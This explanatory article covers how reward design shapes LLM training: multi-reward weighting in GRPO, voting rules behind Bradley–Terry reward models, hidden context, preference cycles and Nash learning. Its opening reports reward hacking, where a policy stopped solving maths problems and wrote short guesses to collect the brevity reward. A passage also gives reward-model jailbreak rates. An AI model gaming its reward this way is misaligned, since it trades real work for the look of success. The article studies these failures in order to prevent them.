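When the rewards for correctness and brevity had equal weights, the policy stopped working through the problems and wrote only guesses. Suppose a full solution is right 60% of the time but always too long, while a guess is right 15% of the time and always short. If each reward is worth 1, a solution earns 0.6 on average and a guess earns 1.15, so switching to guesses raises the combined reward.

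Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 only partly fix this. A solution now earns 0.54 and a guess 0.235, but GRPO standardises rewards within each group. If all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong and two of them are short, those two earn 0.1 and the others 0. Standardising then gives the short answers an advantage of 1.73, the same as if brevity had a weight of 0.5 or 10. The small weight therefore doesn't weaken the incentive for short answers on the problems where continued attempts at a solution matter most.

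The equal-weight reward still failed without the division by the standard deviation, because guesses received more reward on average. Rewarding only solutions that were both correct and short also failed, because a correct but long solution received nothing while a lucky guess received the full reward.

The method that worked gives 0 to any wrong answer, 0.5 to a correct long one and 1 to a correct short one. It cut the average length by 44%, and the model solved almost as many problems as it did when trained on correctness alone. Li and colleagues decide which reward should come first by training briefly on each one separately and choosing the one that changes the policy least. In their mathematics tests, the secondary rewards changed it 2.8 to 23 times as much as correctness did. They acknowledge that a small change doesn't prove a reward matches what the developer wants.

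Adding a reward isn't always harmful. In *Pref-GRPO*, adding a reward for how well the image matched the text raised the UniGenBench score from 69.46 to 70.02 and lowered the aesthetic score only from 6.52 to 6.44.

Li and colleagues used only programmed checks with a yes-or-no result as rewards, so the system could detect when the main requirement had been met. Preference rewards have no built-in passing score, so a developer who wants to give a bonus only to good answers has to set a threshold separately, as Llama 2's developers did for safety.

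## What is lost when preferences are reduced to one number?

A single score can't show who disagrees about an answer or why. Reward models that output a score directly and systems that rank answers before scoring them both reduce each answer to one score, so both need a rule for settling disagreements. The choice of rule can change which answer scores highest.

### Five people and three answers

Suppose five people rank three answers to the same prompt from best to worst. Three people rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. The table shows how many people prefer the answer on the left to each of the other answers.

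| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win share | Majorities won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 1 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | 0 |

Among three options, A beats B and C with 60% of the votes in each comparison, but B has the highest win share because everyone prefers it to C. Removing C puts A ahead of B, 0.6 to 0.4, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

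Averaging individual verdicts is the Borda rule from voting theory. With three answers, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their third. B wins with 7 points, while A gets 6 and C gets 2. These scores are the win shares multiplied by 10. Copeland's rule instead counts how many other answers each answer beats by majority, so it picks A.

A is also the Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other answer in a head-to-head majority vote. Copeland's rule always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one, but the Borda rule may not. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that standard reward-model training inherits this weakness.

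B may be a reasonable choice, since everyone ranks it first or second, while two people rank A last. It is stranger that the Borda result depends on C, which nobody ranks first.

Ranking-based systems can follow either rule at scoring time. Suppose a judge's verdicts vary the way the five people's do, so it prefers A to B 60% of the time. Counting one verdict per pair gives Borda rewards on average. Taking a majority of several votes on each pair before counting, as RRC does, moves the result towards Copeland's rule. With average win shares, GRPO gives A an advantage of 0.46 and B an advantage of 0.93. With majority wins, it gives A 1.22 and B 0.

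### Bradley–Terry scores and hidden context

Scalar reward models learn from people's comparisons of answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, which is how often each answer is preferred to the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a model that can give any answer any score.

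For the five people, the best-fitting scores are 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. These scores imply that B beats A 58% of the time, though 60% of the people prefer A, because the unanimous preference for B over C raises B's score. If the developer kept only the majority label for each pair, A would score highest, so this routine data-cleaning step can change the voting rule.

Siththaranjan and colleagues study "hidden context", which is anything that affects a label but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the labeller was. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This saves most users a little reading, but a poorer student could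 lose the chance to afford college.

Comparisons don't record how much an answer matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, as a result, no method can always rank answers correctly by their average benefit using comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

Under the Borda rule, annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If two of the three people who favour A falsely said they preferred C to B, B's win share would fall from 0.7 to 0.5 and A would lead. One dishonest annotator among thousands would have little effect, but a coordinated group could have more.

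Labelling instructions can be hidden context too. In an Anthropic dataset, annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. A model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the unsafe answer higher for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both.

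Their alternative predicts a distribution of scores for each answer, and the distribution is wide when the labels conflict. Scoring each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution reduced the jailbreak rate to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model trained on both kinds of label. The policy update still uses one number, but the developer can choose a cautious one from the low end of the distribution.

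### How the choice of comparisons changes the reward

The scores in the five-person example are for training data that contains each pair equally often. If the data contained A–B more than twice as often as each other pair, A would score higher than B.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the general result. Let p be the true share of people who prefer one answer in a pair, and q the share that the scores predict. The Bradley–Terry loss then equals

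$$L = \text{constant} + \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\left[\,p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}\,\right]$$

The term in brackets is the KL divergence between the true and predicted preferences, which is zero when they match. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, so training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to people's preferences on the pairs they compared. If some set of scores matches every preference exactly, the weights don't matter once there is enough data. Otherwise, the weights determine which pairs the model gets wrong.

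A single score can match preferences exactly if the winner and loser of each comparison are drawn independently from separate pools of answers. The right score is then the logarithm of an answer's frequency among winners divided by its frequency among losers. Pukdee and colleagues warn that this condition may fail when someone creates the winning answer by editing the losing one, because the winner then depends on the loser.

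In a test of the theory that also used artificial data, with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted preferences were wrong by 2.8 percentage points on average when the data followed the Bradley–Terry model and by 6.6 points when they didn't. The scores approached the same target in both cases, so more comparisons can make them more precise without making the model fit the data.

In a ranking-based system, the reward depends on the answers the policy has just sampled. Suppose the policy writes only A, B and C, and the system rewards each answer by its average win share against the policy's other answers. B gets a higher reward than A whenever C makes up over 20% of the policy's answers. Because C loses to both A and B on average, training makes it rarer. Once C falls below 20%, A gets a higher reward than B. A scalar model trained on balanced comparisons would keep scoring B above A until the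 developer retrained it.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that a pairwise preference model, which predicts what share of people prefer one answer to another, is less sensitive to its training data than a model that gives each answer a single score. If 60% of people prefer A to B, that figure is the same whether or not there is a third answer, C. With limited data, a pairwise model will still be less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of answers. If a system averages the model's predictions over a group of answers, the resulting reward again depends on which answers are in the group.

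### Preferences that form a cycle

The majority preferences of the five people are at least consistent. Scores of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C agree with every majority, but Bradley–Terry training doesn't produce these scores because it fits the percentage of people who prefer each answer in a pair.

Some groups have preferences that no set of scores can match. Suppose a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, which is impossible. A Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, as it does when a judge's verdicts form a cycle.

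Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair of answers is tied, scores can agree with every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. The result concerns only the order of the scores, so replacing Bradley–Terry with another formula for converting scores to probabilities doesn't remove the limit.

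They also estimated how common cycles might be by dividing a population at random among the six possible rankings of three answers. About 6% of the divisions produced a cycle. They proved that a cycle becomes almost certain among many answers if at least three people rank them according to the Plackett–Luce formula with strengths that stay within fixed limits.

The proof is weaker evidence against reward models than it first appears, because its cycles come from asking a fixed number of people about more and more answers. Under that formula, the chance that a person prefers one answer to another follows Bradley–Terry exactly, so the majorities in a large enough population would form no cycles unless some answers were equally strong. A cycle may also be harmless if it involves only mediocre answers. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats all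 of them.

### Evidence on how often cycles occur

Psychologists have long debated whether individuals have cyclic preferences. Munos and colleagues cite studies from 1969 and 2015, and note that a population can have cyclic preferences even if no individual does. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 paper that found cyclic preferences in real data. None of this shows how often such preferences occur when people compare chatbot answers.

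The available counts of cycles concern other kinds of choices. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared language models by majority vote among measures such as accuracy, speed and output length, and found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of the knowledge test MMLU. It tried every set of three measures from a list of six and counted a subject if any set produced a cycle, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a typical set does. The cycles also reflect conflicts between measures, not between people.

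Language models can have cyclic preferences, choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. *Voting with the Graph* treated these cycles as errors, but *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a model may switch between several consistent orders of preference. Combining its choices can then produce a cycle, as it can with groups of people. If so, deleting choices to break the cycle would hide that the model was applying more than one standard.

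### Training against other policies

Nash learning from human feedback, the method that Munos and colleagues introduced, doesn't give each answer a fixed score. It trains a pairwise preference model and then looks for a policy that holds up against every rival:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a person prefers an answer from policy π to one from policy π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. In the five-person example, this policy always writes A. In the cycle with three equal groups, it writes each answer a third of the time.

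Munos and colleagues also consider three groups whose preferences form a cycle, one with 31.3% of the population and the others with 34.3% each. A reward model scores one answer slightly above the rest, so a policy that only maximises reward always writes that answer. The Nash policy writes the three answers 34.3%, 34.3% and 31.3% of the time. The contrast is smaller in practice because the KL penalty limits how much a tiny difference in reward can change the policy.

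Nash learning doesn't always protect minorities. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium policy always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one. The two people who rank A last would therefore always get A, whereas the Borda rule would give them their favourite. If there is no Condorcet winner, the policy mixes at least three answers.

With a KL penalty, the equilibrium is unique, and Munos and colleagues' training algorithm provably approaches it. After T steps, the KL divergence between the policy and the equilibrium is at most

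$$\frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)}$$

where τ is the strength of the penalty. If τ is 0.1, the formula guarantees a divergence of at most 0.1 after about 8,000 steps. The proof assumes a separate adjustable probability for every answer, which a real language model doesn't have.

In a test on text summaries, a large language model chose the best Nash policy's summary 59.8% of the time over one from a policy trained with a reward model. Munos and colleagues say this doesn't show that Nash learning is better, partly because the two policies learned from different models of preference.

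### Win rate as a reward

Self-play preference optimisation reaches a similar goal with a simpler reward. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reward an answer by how often it beats answers from the current policy:

$$r_t(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_t}\left[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\right]$$

This is an average win share, like the one that moved the policy from B to A in the five-person example. The update still uses a number, but one that changes as the policy changes.

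Swamy and colleagues proved that the average of all the policies produced during training approaches the Nash equilibrium, and does so faster when one option clearly beats the rest. The last policy might keep cycling. *Pref-GRPO* uses almost the same reward, but the proof doesn't cover GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

The experiments used simple choices and simulated robots, not language models. When preferences among three options formed a cycle, self-play came very close to the equilibrium, while training with a reward model usually settled on one option. When the researchers flipped some preference labels at random, the reward model did noticeably better than self-play on some robot tasks, probably because it averages out errors.

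Swamy and colleagues say that training with a reward model is like choosing a Copeland winner, but this only seems to contradict the Borda result. Their formula adds up the strengths of preferences instead of counting majorities, so it gives the Borda winner. The two rules agree when every preference is unanimous.

### More than one number per answer

A general preference model gives each answer a vector, or list of numbers, and calculates preferences from pairs of vectors. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes a scalar reward model as the special case with one number per answer. The model can represent cycles, as a small example with two numbers shows. Let the log-odds that answer i beats answer j be

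$$s_{ij} = 0.8\,(a_i b_j - b_i a_j)$$

where (a, b) is an answer's vector. Place A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87), which are equally spaced around a circle. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability of 67%. With enough numbers per answer, this kind of formula can match any set of pairwise probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. That guarantees only that suitable vectors exist, not that training will find them.

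*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reports that its models predicted cyclic preferences better than Bradley–Terry models built from the same 2-billion-parameter language model. A scalar model can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right.

Producing vectors also takes less compute than having a judge read every pair, because the model reads each answer only once. To train a policy, however, the system still has to turn each answer's comparisons into a reward, for example by averaging its win rate. The vectors preserve information about disagreement until that step, which resolves the disagreement according to the averaging rule.

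### Why one number is often good enough

Many disagreements are closer to noise than to a conflict of values. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry training generally ranks answers by their average benefit if the differences between people's judgements are random and have the same distribution for every answer. That assumption is plausible when annotators want the same thing and sometimes misread an answer, but less so in the Pell Grant example, where one group consistently has more at stake.

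Some conflicts also disappear when the reward model gets more context. If the prompt describes a student from a low-income family, the model can score answers about grants highly for that student without doing so for everyone.

A chatbot usually gives a user one answer, so even with a perfect record of people's preferences, any rule for choosing that answer will disappoint people who prefer a different one. The Borda winner is often a reasonable compromise, and most careful annotators should agree when a question has a correct answer. The case for a more complex method is strongest when people disagree systematically, the missing context can't go into the prompt, and the choice of rule changes which answer wins.
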